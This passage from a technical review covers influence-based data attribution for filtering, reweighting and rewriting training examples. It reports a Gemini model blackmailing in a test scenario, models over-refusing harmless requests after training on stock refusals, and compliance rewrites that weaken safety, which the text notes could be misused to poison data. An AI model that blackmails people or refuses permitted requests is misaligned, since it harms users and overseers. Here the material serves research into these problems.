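Li and colleagues' last reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions estimate changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters equally far, by 0.13 in their units, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. However, this shows only that the distance moved is a poor guide to behaviour, and an influence score also depends on the direction.

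Poor scores can explain why EK-FAC did badly on the risky financial advice test. They explain the failures on broad behaviours less convincingly, because the judge and the probe worked well on the financial advice but still failed on most of the broad behaviours. The same pipeline also succeeded on refusal with the same 25,000 examples.

### Had the model learned the behaviour earlier?

If mid-training had already taught the behaviours, fine-tuning might only make the model act more consistently as an assistant, and the behaviours would appear whichever examples a developer removed. Rosser and Lee consider this the most likely explanation for most of the behaviours.

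They tested it by fine-tuning the same checkpoint on only coding problems, and separately on only reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and presenting both sides. Bold text and validation of feelings were less common, and refusal did not increase. When they added the quarter of the examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, the model refused more often than the one trained without the top 10%. So refusal depends on particular examples, which they could find using the rankings.

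They also checked whether the model already showed these behaviours before fine-tuning. This was difficult because the model often lost track of the question at that stage, and only 14.5% of its answers passed the test for usable replies. They therefore tried starting its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its mid-training data, and separately tried counting only its usable answers. Either change brought its results closer to the fine-tuned model's on every measure, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. A clear difference remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal.

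In another test, they took answers in which the released model showed a behaviour, cut them off just before it appeared, and had both the released model and the model before fine-tuning continue them. For most behaviours, the two continued in the same way. The exceptions were refusal and validation of feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught those two behaviours.

The model could have learned the rest during mid-training, because that stage included the Tulu 3 dataset, which Ai2 also drew on for the fine-tuning data. Deleting an example from the fine-tuning set may therefore leave a copy that the model has already learned from.

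If this explanation is right, filtering should work better on a model that has not been through mid-training. Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment from the end of pretraining for two behaviours. They had to train four times as long before the model acted coherently as an assistant. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially when they removed the top 10% of examples for validation of feelings. Training on a narrow set of examples also reproduced the behaviours less fully than before. These results support the explanation only weakly, because models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too.

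Rosser and Lee ran a test on bold text that didn't depend on any ranking. They stripped the double asterisks that mark bold text from the training data and repeated the fine-tuning, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Neither poor scores nor leftover bold examples can explain this, so the model must have learned the habit from earlier training or from related formatting still in the data, such as headings and lists.

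A reader who tried to replicate this experiment with Claude's help found instead that removing bold did help when it was removed from the right data, which the reader thought included more than the coding examples. In the original experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of answers with bold text from 29% to 96%. The reader could not reproduce that rise, and found that the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning. The reader warned that the attempt was quick, might contain subtle errors, and might have used different questions. If the 69% figure is right, the model had learned most of the habit before fine-tuning, as Rosser and Lee suspected, but their experiment is less reliable evidence for that.

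Filtering did not remove the model's habit of validating feelings. This is hard to explain, because the model seems to have learned the habit in fine-tuning and few examples contain the validating phrase. Either the rankings missed the relevant examples, or the model can learn the habit from text that never uses the phrase.

### Is the behaviour spread across the data?

A ranking can beat random removal only if some examples matter more than others. If all 25,000 examples contributed equally to a behaviour, removing any tenth of them would take away a tenth of the total influence. If the data were so redundant that any 5,000 examples taught the behaviour in full, removing any quarter would have no effect.

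The results of fine-tuning on coding problems alone fit both this explanation and the previous one. The coding answers may each teach a little of the assistant's general manner, or they may bring out a manner the model already has. Rosser and Lee acknowledge that their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team separated the two possibilities more clearly in its own models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. A June 2026 follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examines three of these traits: Gemini expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

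The researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of responses to them. The model still doubted the date and blackmailed when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but largely did not when trained on OLMo's original responses, which came from two other companies' models. The fine-tuning responses were therefore the main cause of these two traits, and earlier training had not made them permanent. Negative emotion, by contrast, depended on the choice of prompts but hardly on which model had written the responses.

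They then looked for the prompts that mattered. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where either response involved role-play. They changed only those prompts and compared the results:

| Change to the chosen prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Is the trait present? |
|---|---|---|
| Use Gemini's responses | OLMo's | Yes |
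| Use OLMo's responses | Gemini's | No |
| Delete the prompts | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |

The researchers had found a small set of examples that could produce or prevent the trait, but deleting those examples had almost no effect. They suggest that the model still learns the trait from related behaviour elsewhere in the data. Gemini's other responses may contain milder forms of the trait, or may be typical of an assistant that has it. OLMo's responses counteract the trait by showing the model another way to respond to those prompts, which deletion does not do.

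Removal can therefore fail even when the ranking found the right examples. Google DeepMind concludes that removal-based attribution methods suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not behaviours that any large enough part of the data can cause.

Blackmail seems to be of the second kind. Almost every subset of Gemini's responses that the researchers added to OLMo's data increased it, including a set of 89 refusals and related responses that made up less than 1% of the data. Date confusion instead rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. These results are preliminary, and the researchers chose the subsets by guessing what might matter. The blackmail scores are also harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't notice the opportunity for blackmail will score well.

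The experiments count against subliminal learning as an explanation for how traits spread. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by a model that started from the same parameters. The traits still transferred between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which started from different parameters.

In the discussion of Rosser and Lee's post, a researcher said that a trait had similarly persisted after his team removed every sample that seemed likely to teach it. He suspects that the text contains many small cues, too scattered for a person to recognise, which together strengthen a persona that has the trait. One of the post's authors thought the cues might instead be subtle but meaningful, so that an expert on the subject could spot a slight slant in every sample. A better reader could help only if the second explanation is right.

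Refusal may be easier to filter because the model needs specific examples to learn when to refuse. Goodfire found a removable cause in preference data that also concerned harmful requests, and the top-ranked pairs directly rewarded compliance. Before scoring any examples, a developer can check whether a behaviour depends on specific ones by fine-tuning on a part of the data unrelated to the behaviour. If the behaviour still appears, removing a small set of examples is unlikely to help.

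### Comparing methods at equal cost

Beating random removal is a low standard for a method that needs as much compute as attribution. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter one. It argues that attribution should lead to a general rule for choosing data, such as one based on a property that harmful documents share, and that the rule should beat less compute-intensive methods on new data when every method has the same total budget.

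The budget includes the compute used to find the rule for selecting data. Suppose scoring and analysis take 100 GPU-hours and training takes 900. If a classifier could select the data in only 5 GPU-hours, the other 95 could go to more training or to testing different data mixtures. At the prices in Goodfire's study, a gradient method would have to beat a probe combined with $290 of extra spending.

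Matlin and colleagues propose a test in which researchers would use attribution on one set of documents to build a classifier or token filter. They would then apply it to a separate set without computing new attribution scores, and train a one-billion-parameter model on ten billion of the selected tokens. They would run each method at least three times and allow accuracy on other tasks to drop by no more than 0.5 points. Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale if the classifier or filter failed to beat the best method that needs less compute on two different target abilities.

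They have not run this test. They point out that IF-Guide has not met the standard, because nobody has shown that what it learned about toxic text carries over to a new corpus, or that it outperforms a low-compute token classifier once the compute for EK-FAC is counted.

The standard may be too strict for a developer who only wants to repair one model. A ranking that fixes that model is good enough, even if the developer learns nothing from it about other data. More training is also a poor use of the spare budget if it doesn't make the model less toxic. A fairer comparison for trust metrics might be to spend the money on a better judge or on people to check the judge's ratings.

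When a removal fails, Matlin and colleagues also recommend checking the scores separately, by comparing the effects they predict with the results of retraining small models. For the broad behaviours in OLMo, this check would show whether the EK-FAC scores were inaccurate, or whether they were accurate and none of the examples mattered much.

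## Is it better to rewrite an example than to remove it?

Rewriting an example can work better than removing it, because the model then learns a different response to the same prompt instead of only losing what it learned from the original. In Google DeepMind's date-confusion experiment, training on new responses to the chosen prompts prevented a trait that deleting those prompts barely changed.

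Rewriting an example can have a larger effect than removing it, as the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows. Deleting the 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2, the mean of the remaining numbers, whereas replacing it with −2 lowers the mean to 1. However, replacing any of the four numbers with −2 would lower the mean, by 1.5 on average if the number is chosen at random. Replacing the 10 lowers it by 3, so half of that drop comes from the new value and only half from choosing the right number to replace.

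The same reasoning applies to a language model. An influence score for the original example doesn't measure the effect of the new response, so it can only help a developer choose which examples to rewrite. To find out how much choosing by influence score helps, researchers have to rewrite randomly chosen examples in the same way and compare the results.

### Changing labels in a classifier

Rewriting is simplest in classification, where the replacement comes from a short list of labels. In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) scored each training example by its effect on the loss over a small, clean validation set. If giving an example more weight would raise that loss by more than a chosen threshold, they changed its label. They then retrained the model.

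With two classes, they switched the label. With more than two, the new label indicates only that the example does not belong to its original class. If p is the probability the model gives to the original label, the loss on the example changes from −log p to −log(1 − p). Wang and colleagues used the same formula to penalise toxic sentences.

The gradient of the new loss is −p/(1 − p) times the gradient of the old one. Relabelling therefore removes the old gradient and adds another in the opposite direction, which gives

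predicted effect of relabelling = predicted effect of removal × 1/(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, relabelling should help twice as much as removal, and when p is 0.9, ten times as much. Kong and colleagues present this as a proof that relabelling harmful examples gives a lower test loss than discarding them. But the proof assumes that each change is very small and that the examples act independently. Reversing a label that the model is 90% sure of is a large change, so the formula is least reliable when p is high, which is also when it predicts the largest benefit from relabelling.

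Relabelling did best in most of the experiments. With logistic regression, it had the lowest or joint-lowest test loss on nine of ten datasets, although several of the differences were tiny. The table shows some of the results, including three with neural networks. The researchers had not corrupted any labels in these tests.

| Dataset and model | Original data | Random relabelling | Harmful examples removed | Harmful examples relabelled |
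|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| Handwritten digits, six-layer convolutional network | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Photographs, six-layer convolutional network | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 0.605 |
| Photographs, two-layer convolutional network | 1.164 | 1.625 | 1.172 | 1.263 |

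The last row shows the risk of relabelling the wrong examples. The smaller network classified the photographs poorly even with the original data, and Kong and colleagues think this made the harmful examples harder to identify. Removing the selected examples barely changed the loss, but relabelling them raised it by 9%.

Relabelling too many examples can also make a model worse. In a test with 11,684 images of the digits 1 and 7, relabelling 71 images lowered the test loss from 0.025 to 0.021, but relabelling 530 raised it to 0.090. Relabelling helped far more when the labels were wrong. After the researchers switched 80% of the labels, relabelling 6,589 images lowered the test loss from 1.60 to 0.04.

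This success depends on trustworthy validation data. With 40% of the labels wrong, the test loss was 0.52 without correction. Relabelling reduced it to 0.34 with 100 validation images and to 0.08 with 1,000.

Some of the benefit of relabelling doesn't require attribution. Computing influence scores for the six-layer network trained on photographs took seven to nine hours, while finding the examples with the highest training loss took under a second. With 40% of the labels wrong, relabelling those examples raised accuracy from 56% to 77%.

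### Teaching a model to abstain

A replacement for a language model's response can't be picked from a short list of alternatives, so someone has to write it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested rewriting on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B, each on the same 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 dataset.

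Their target was the log-likelihood of short abstentions in reply to 300 questions, most of which either had no known answer or rested on a false premise. The researchers ranked the training examples by EK-FAC influence score and selected the 1,600 highest-ranked (2.5% of the data), which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-ranked, which should weaken it. One high-ranked example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. One low-ranked example pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

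They changed each selection in four ways:

- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight in the loss.
- They replaced each response with one of 80 general-purpose abstentions, such as a statement that the model cannot verify the question's premises.
- They replaced each response with one of 20 statements of willingness to comply.

For each version, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order, and they did the same with randomly selected examples. Another language model then judged whether the retrained models abstained on 1,800 test questions.

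Deleting or doubling examples had weak effects that varied during training and between models. Neither reliably did better than changing random examples, and the effect sometimes went the wrong way. For instance, deleting high-ranked examples could make a model abstain more. Using other weights, or selecting between 1.25% and 5% of the data, did not produce a consistent pattern. Removing examples from OLMo's fine-tuning data also failed.

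Inserting abstentions into the examples made the models abstain more often, and inserting statements of compliance made them abstain less often. The effect generally grew as the researchers rewrote more examples. The table shows recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, after the researchers inserted abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
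|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The gain in recall came with a loss of precision. Rewriting the lowest-ranked examples for OLMo 2 7B reduced the share of its abstentions that were correct from 77% to 68%. Accuracy, which counts both answerable and unanswerable questions, stayed at 70%. Across all four models and both selections, accuracy moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. The models abstained more often, but their decisions about when to abstain were hardly better overall.

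The largest gains were on the two kinds of question in the target, those with no known answer and those with a false premise, so the model had not simply become more reluctant to answer questions in general. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples did not consistently beat rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues also found little sign of wider damage to OLMo 2 1B. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to between 36% and 37%, but rewriting random examples caused a similar fall.

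### How much credit attribution deserves

Rewriting gives the model 1,600 new examples of abstention and deletion gives it none, so a better result from rewriting doesn't show that the influence scores were good. A better test of the scores is whether rewriting the examples they select raises recall more than rewriting random ones. For OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the lowest-ranked examples raised recall by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random ones, so choosing examples by attribution added about 13 points. For Gemma, the advantage over random rewriting was only 2 points with the lowest-ranked examples but 15 with the highest-ranked.

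Rewriting both ends of the ranking helped, even though the highest-ranked examples should already have been teaching abstention. Luo and colleagues examined the models' activations and found that both ends contained a higher proportion of prompts related to unanswerability than the data as a whole. A new abstention probably has more effect on a relevant question than on, say, a request for code, so the quality of the original response matters less. In a comparison on OLMo 2 1B, choosing examples by the absolute value of their score was also among the best methods for strengthening abstention.

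This could explain why the same scores can be useful for rewriting and nearly useless for removal. Removal depends on the sign of the score and on what the model learned from the original response, while rewriting mainly requires the scores to identify prompts relevant to the behaviour.

If so, a method that uses less compute to find relevant prompts might work as well. The researchers tested several, again on OLMo 2 1B. A probe for unanswerable questions was about as good as influence scores for weakening abstention but much worse for strengthening it, perhaps because many of the examples it selected already contained abstentions. TRAK, gradient similarity and training loss also had smaller effects than EK-FAC in the long run.

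These comparisons are more convincing than the random control alone, but they leave out two alternatives. A developer who wanted better abstention would probably start by either using a language-model judge to find unanswerable questions that received confident answers, or adding 1,600 new examples of good abstention without changing the original data.

The rankings were at least partly reusable across models. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their highest-ranked examples and 49.5% of their lowest-ranked, whereas random selections would share 2.5%. When the researchers used the smaller OLMo model's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples still generally worked better than rewriting random ones.

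### Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusals of harmful requests as the target. They measured the results early in fine-tuning, while the model's safety was still improving, because the Tulu 3 data already contains safety training. The table gives scores on five of their ten measures. WJB-Harmful contains harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, DAN contains attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and WildGuard and HarmBench also test responses to harmful requests. On XSTest, a low score can mean the model refuses harmless requests. Higher is better in every column.

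| Change | Examples | WJB-Harmful | DAN | WildGuard | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.937 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Highest-ranked | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.952 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Lowest-ranked | 0.831 | 0.700 | 0.947 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.673 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Highest-ranked | 0.334 | 0.567 | 0.514 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
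| Rewritten to comply | Lowest-ranked | 0.471 | 0.547 | 0.657 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.520 | 0.677 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Doubled in weight | Highest-ranked | 0.779 | 0.660 | 0.924 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Doubled in weight | Lowest-ranked | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.935 | 0.863 | 0.544 |
| Doubled in weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.663 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Deleted | Highest-ranked | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.947 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
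| Deleted | Lowest-ranked | 0.784 | 0.677 | 0.932 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.643 | 0.921 | 0.806 | 0.600 |

Rewriting the highest-ranked examples as refusals raised the WJB-Harmful score from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples left it almost unchanged. On the four safety tests in the table, deleting examples by influence score gave results within about 0.03 of deleting random ones. The paper gives no error bars, and random deletion lowered the HarmBench score by 0.035, so the 0.018 gain there from rewriting is too small to count as an improvement.

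Making the model less safe was much easier. On WJB-Harmful, statements of compliance did almost as much damage in random examples as in the highest-ranked ones, so attribution added little. It added more on HarmBench, where the score fell to 0.416 with the highest-ranked examples and 0.631 with random ones. Someone could misuse the same technique to corrupt training data.

The greater safety seems to have come with over-refusal, meaning the model turned down more harmless requests. Rewriting the highest-ranked examples as refusals halved the XSTest score. But rewriting them as statements of compliance lowered it to the same value, which over-refusal is unlikely to explain. The benchmark pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that really are unsafe, according to *XSTest*, a description of it by the Stanford group AIMS. If the score covers both kinds, it could fall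 because the model refuses too much or too little.

The other test with harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak, does not clearly show whether training a model to refuse causes over-refusal. Its score rose from 0.644 to 0.764 when the model learned to refuse, and fell to 0.288 when it learned to comply. A refusal rate would change in this way, but the paper presents higher scores as better. Over-refusal is still the most likely explanation for the XSTest result in models trained to refuse, and Luo and colleagues interpret it that way.

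### Writing a better replacement

Luo and colleagues blame the over-refusal on their broad target, but the wording of the new responses may also have contributed. The responses came from 100 stock refusals that cite safety rules or harmful content without discussing the particular request.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this kind of wording matters. Kim and Kim fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests, and varied only the wording of the refusals. The usual form opens with a stock statement such as "I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. Llama-3.1-8B trained on such refusals complied with only 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts, refusing, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon.

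When the researchers kept the reason but deleted the stock statement, compliance with the harmless prompts rose to 71%, and to 80% when the reason named the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial features of a prompt, such as an alarming word.

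Another remedy is to train the model on harmless requests that contain those features. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that finds the phrases in harmful training prompts that trigger refusals and writes harmless prompts around them. Fine-tuning with 248 such prompts reduced over-refusal more than fine-tuning with about 22,000 ordinary ones.

Attribution can also be used to score the rewritten example instead of the original. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's answers with "I don't know" on questions it usually got wrong, then kept the rewritten examples whose gradients best matched the average for all of them. To limit over-refusal, it gave less weight in training to examples whose gradients resembled the average gradient for saying "I don't know" to questions the model could answer. The paper reports fewer false answers and better overall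 performance than earlier methods of this kind.

### Which behaviours have a correct replacement

Rewriting suits behaviours for which a developer can specify the right response. The developer can correct the label on a mislabelled email, replace a false statement with a true one, or change the response to a harmful request into a refusal. Preference pairs are even easier to fix, because swapping the two responses requires no new text. Someone with the relevant knowledge could replace bad medical or financial advice with good advice.

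Some biases don't come from errors that rewriting could correct. If a dataset mentions male physicians far more often than female ones, every sentence may be accurate and only the proportions wrong. Reweighting or adding examples seems more natural there. The safety experiment also gives no reason to expect that more refusals will reduce bias. Rewriting the highest-ranked examples as refusals changed the model's score on BBQ, a test of stereotyping, only from 0.368 to 0.365.

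For diffuse traits, a developer may not know what to correct. Using another model's responses, as Google DeepMind did, avoids this problem but could introduce the other model's faults. Rewriting can also miss the cause, as it did in Rosser and Lee's experiment with bold text.

Even for abstention, the right replacement depends on the question. Luo and colleagues inserted an abstention into every selected example, whether or not the question had an answer, which may be one reason their models wrongly abstained more often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) recommends leaving out questions that a model gets wrong at first but is learning to answer during fine-tuning, because "I don't know" would work against that learning. A developer could also have people read the selected examples and rewrite only those that need it, which is far more practical for 1,600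 examples than for 64,000.

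## What does a gain in trustworthiness cost in task performance?

Changing training data to improve a trust metric can make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. Rewriting responses as refusals probably made OLMo 2 7B turn down more harmless requests, and IF-Guide made larger models less fluent. A developer can limit such losses by estimating how each example affects task performance as well as the trust metric.

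### Where the cost comes from

Some useful content disappears along with the bad, especially when a developer deletes whole documents instead of single tokens.

Removing any examples leaves the model with less data to learn from, which can lower task performance. Removing the same amount of data at random shows how much of the drop comes from having less data, and any further drop comes from the choice of examples. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, for example, the choice of sentences added little to the drop.

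A loss in task performance is harder to avoid when the same example improves that performance and worsens the trust metric. A census record of a highly paid man with a degree teaches a model that education predicts income, but also that being a man does. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, generated 150 training points for a simple classifier. Most improved its accuracy and most made it less fair, so at least some did both.

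Other examples harm both trustworthiness and task performance. A mislabelled record can make a model less accurate and less fair, in which case removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) reports that logistic regression models trained on far fewer examples, chosen by influence, matched or beat the accuracy of models trained on the full data.

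### Scoring each example twice

To estimate how each example affects both trustworthiness and task performance, a developer can compute two influence scores for it. The first uses the target function for the trust metric. The second replaces that function with a measure of task performance, such as the average log-probability of correct answers on a validation set. The second score adds little computation because both use the same training gradients.

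Suppose a developer may remove two of four examples. The table shows the predicted effect of removing each one, in percentage points.

| Example removed | Change in bias gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Ranking by bias alone selects A and B, which reduces the gap by 1.4 points and accuracy by 0.4. If the developer allows no predicted loss of accuracy, the best pair is B and C, which reduces the gap by 1.1 points and leaves accuracy unchanged. Protecting accuracy therefore makes the reduction in the gap 0.3 points smaller.

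The constraint should apply to the total change in accuracy. If the developer ruled out every example whose own removal lowers accuracy, only B and D could be removed, and the gap would fall by just 0.8 points. Removing C is acceptable because the accuracy gained by removing B offsets the loss.

A developer can also combine the two effects into one number, the reduction in bias plus μ times the change in accuracy. Any μ between 0.75 and 1 selects B and C here. A smaller μ selects A and B, and a larger one selects B and D. IF-Guide combines effects in this way when it subtracts the influence on harmless text from the influence on toxic text. A constraint is easier to set, because a developer is more likely to know how much accuracy they can give up than what μ should be.

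Reweighting gives the developer more options than removal. Suppose the developer may change all four examples, and that halving an example's weight has half the effect of removing it. They could then remove B, C and D and reduce A's weight by 40%. The predicted gap would fall by 1.62 points, again with no change in accuracy.

All these figures are predictions, and a selection that exactly meets a constraint has no margin for error. If the accuracy prediction for each example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points and no bias, the true change from removing B and C is negative half the time. Changing many examples together adds more error. It is safer to require a small predicted gain and then check it by retraining.

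### Choosing weights for fairness

Researchers developed this approach for classifiers that make decisions about people, where fairness has a precise formula. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive predictions to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose correct label is positive.

The amount of accuracy lost depends on whether fairness is defined as equal opportunity or demographic parity. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group have a positive label. A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Any classifier that gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions must get at least 10% of all predictions wrong, whatever data it was trained on.

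According to the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), reweighting can keep accuracy higher than changing labels or hiding the sensitive attribute, though it can make classifiers less stable. Most earlier reweighting methods gave the same weight to everyone with the same group and label. *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) instead gave each example its own weight.

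They suspected that much of the bias came from wrong labels, such as unqualified people in a favoured group whom someone had labelled as qualified. Reducing the weight of those examples could then improve fairness without losing useful information. They chose the weights with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums:

minimise Σ wᵢ

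subject to Σ wᵢbᵢ = −G, Σ wᵢuᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1

Here wᵢ is the fraction of example i's weight to remove, so 1 means removing the example entirely. Removing it is predicted to change the fairness gap by bᵢ and the validation loss by uᵢ, and G is the current gap. The programme looks for the smallest total change that closes the gap without raising the predicted loss. If no such weights exist, it reduces the gap as far as possible within a limit on the total weight removed.

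Li and Liu proved that some reweighting of this kind can improve predicted fairness without reducing predicted accuracy if two conditions hold. The gradients for fairness and accuracy must not lie along the same line, and the training examples' gradients must together span parameter space. Lowering weights alone can then move the parameters in any direction. This is because the training gradients sum to zero at the optimum, so taking weight from one example has the same first-order effect as adding weight to all the others.

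The proof guarantees only some improvement in the predictions, which may leave much of the gap. On the Adult dataset of 45,222 census records, Li and Liu found that the predictions closely matched the results of retraining when they removed single examples. When they removed groups of 250, the correlation between the two stayed high but the errors grew. They therefore added two settings that tighten or relax the constraints, and tuned them on the validation set.

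They tested the method on Adult, on the Compas reoffending data, and on two smaller datasets about crime and credit. The models were logistic regressions and two-layer neural networks, in which they reweighted and retrained only the last layer. They point to nine comparisons on Adult and Compas in which fairness improved while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and two in which accuracy fell a little. Most of the competing methods improved fairness but clearly reduced accuracy.

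These conditions favour influence functions because the models are small and the trained part has a convex loss. The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the test labels. If they share the bias of the training labels, a fairer model is scored as wrong whenever it predicts the correct label instead of the biased one.

### Adjusting a model without retraining it

Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, skipped the retraining. Influence functions predict how the parameters would move if a developer removed a set S of examples, so the researchers simply moved them there:

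new θ = θ + (1/n) Σ H⁻¹∇L(z), summed over the examples z in S

They ranked examples by their influence on the fairness gap and chose the size of S that gave the fairest model on validation data. After they adjusted for the 500 most influential examples, the demographic parity gap on test data fell from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.22 to 0.01 on a dataset about public health insurance.

This approach avoids one weakness of attribution. The developer tests the adjusted model itself, so it doesn't matter whether retraining without those examples would have produced the same model. For the same reason, the approach's success is not evidence that deleting the examples and retraining would work.

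The researchers also adjusted BERT-based toxicity classifiers using CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The gap is the difference between how often a classifier labels comments toxic when they mention Muslims and when they don't. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on non-toxic comments.

| Trained part of the classifier | Gap before | Gap after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
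|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.246 | 0.011 | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Non-linear classifier | 0.261 | 0.008 | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| 4 prompt tokens | 0.268 | 0.042 | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| 8 prompt tokens | 0.254 | 0.071 | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| 10 prompt tokens | 0.234 | 0.089 | 58.3% | 56.6% |

A classifier that gives every comment the same label has a balanced accuracy of 50% and no gap, so the losses are larger than they look. The linear classifier started only 8.4 points above 50% and lost 1.3 of those points, or 15% of its useful performance. With four prompt tokens, the loss was 31%.

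The effect on task performance was more favourable under equalised odds, which compares the groups separately for truly toxic and truly non-toxic comments. A perfect classifier satisfies this definition. Adjusting the linear and non-linear classifiers for it reduced the gap from more than 0.31 to about 0.13 and raised balanced accuracy by 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

Sattigeri and colleagues also derived a version that should lower both the loss and the unfairness on the validation set. They dropped it because it had no consistent benefit in early experiments. This is some evidence against two-score selection, although they give no details of those experiments.

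### Removing examples that hurt the worst-served group

Chhabra and colleagues tested removal with a random control. They computed separate scores for accuracy, fairness and resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the classifier), and removed up to 5% of the training data according to one score at a time. The four datasets were a bank's marketing records, photographs of celebrities, comments labelled for toxicity, and Adult. The main model was logistic regression.

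Removing examples by fairness score made the models fairer, while removing them at random did not. Removing examples by accuracy score helped much less, except on the bank data, where accuracy rose by about 10%. Few examples in the other datasets seem to have been damaging accuracy, so a developer could not count on finding enough of them to make up for any accuracy lost by improving fairness.

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) measured fairness by accuracy on the group where a model does worst. In one task, a model classified celebrities as old or young. Most of the old people in the training photographs were men and most of the young people were women, so the model did badly on old women and young men.

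They used TRAK to estimate how each training example i affected the model's performance on each group g, written τ(g, i), and combined the estimates into one score:

A(i) = Σ_g e^ℓ(g) τ(g, i) / Σ_g e^ℓ(g)

where ℓ(g) is the model's loss on group g. Groups with a higher loss count for more, but the others still count. With two groups whose losses are 1.0 and 0.2, the weights are 69% and 31%. An example that hurts one group but greatly helps the other can therefore stay in the data. The researchers removed every example with a negative score and retrained.

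The usual alternative is to delete examples at random from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy on the worst-served group, then the average accuracy across groups, both in percent.

| Dataset | Original data | Groups made equal | Negative scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs, age | 56.7 / 78.0 | 68.5 / 77.6 | 75.6 / 81.1 |
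| Celebrity photographs, blond hair | 45.9 / 82.6 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 90.0 / 91.1 |
| Birds on land or water | 57.9 / 83.4 | 85.5 / 87.0 | 87.2 / 91.5 |
| Pairs of sentences | 67.2 / 80.9 | 67.8 / 73.6 | 75.5 / 81.5 |

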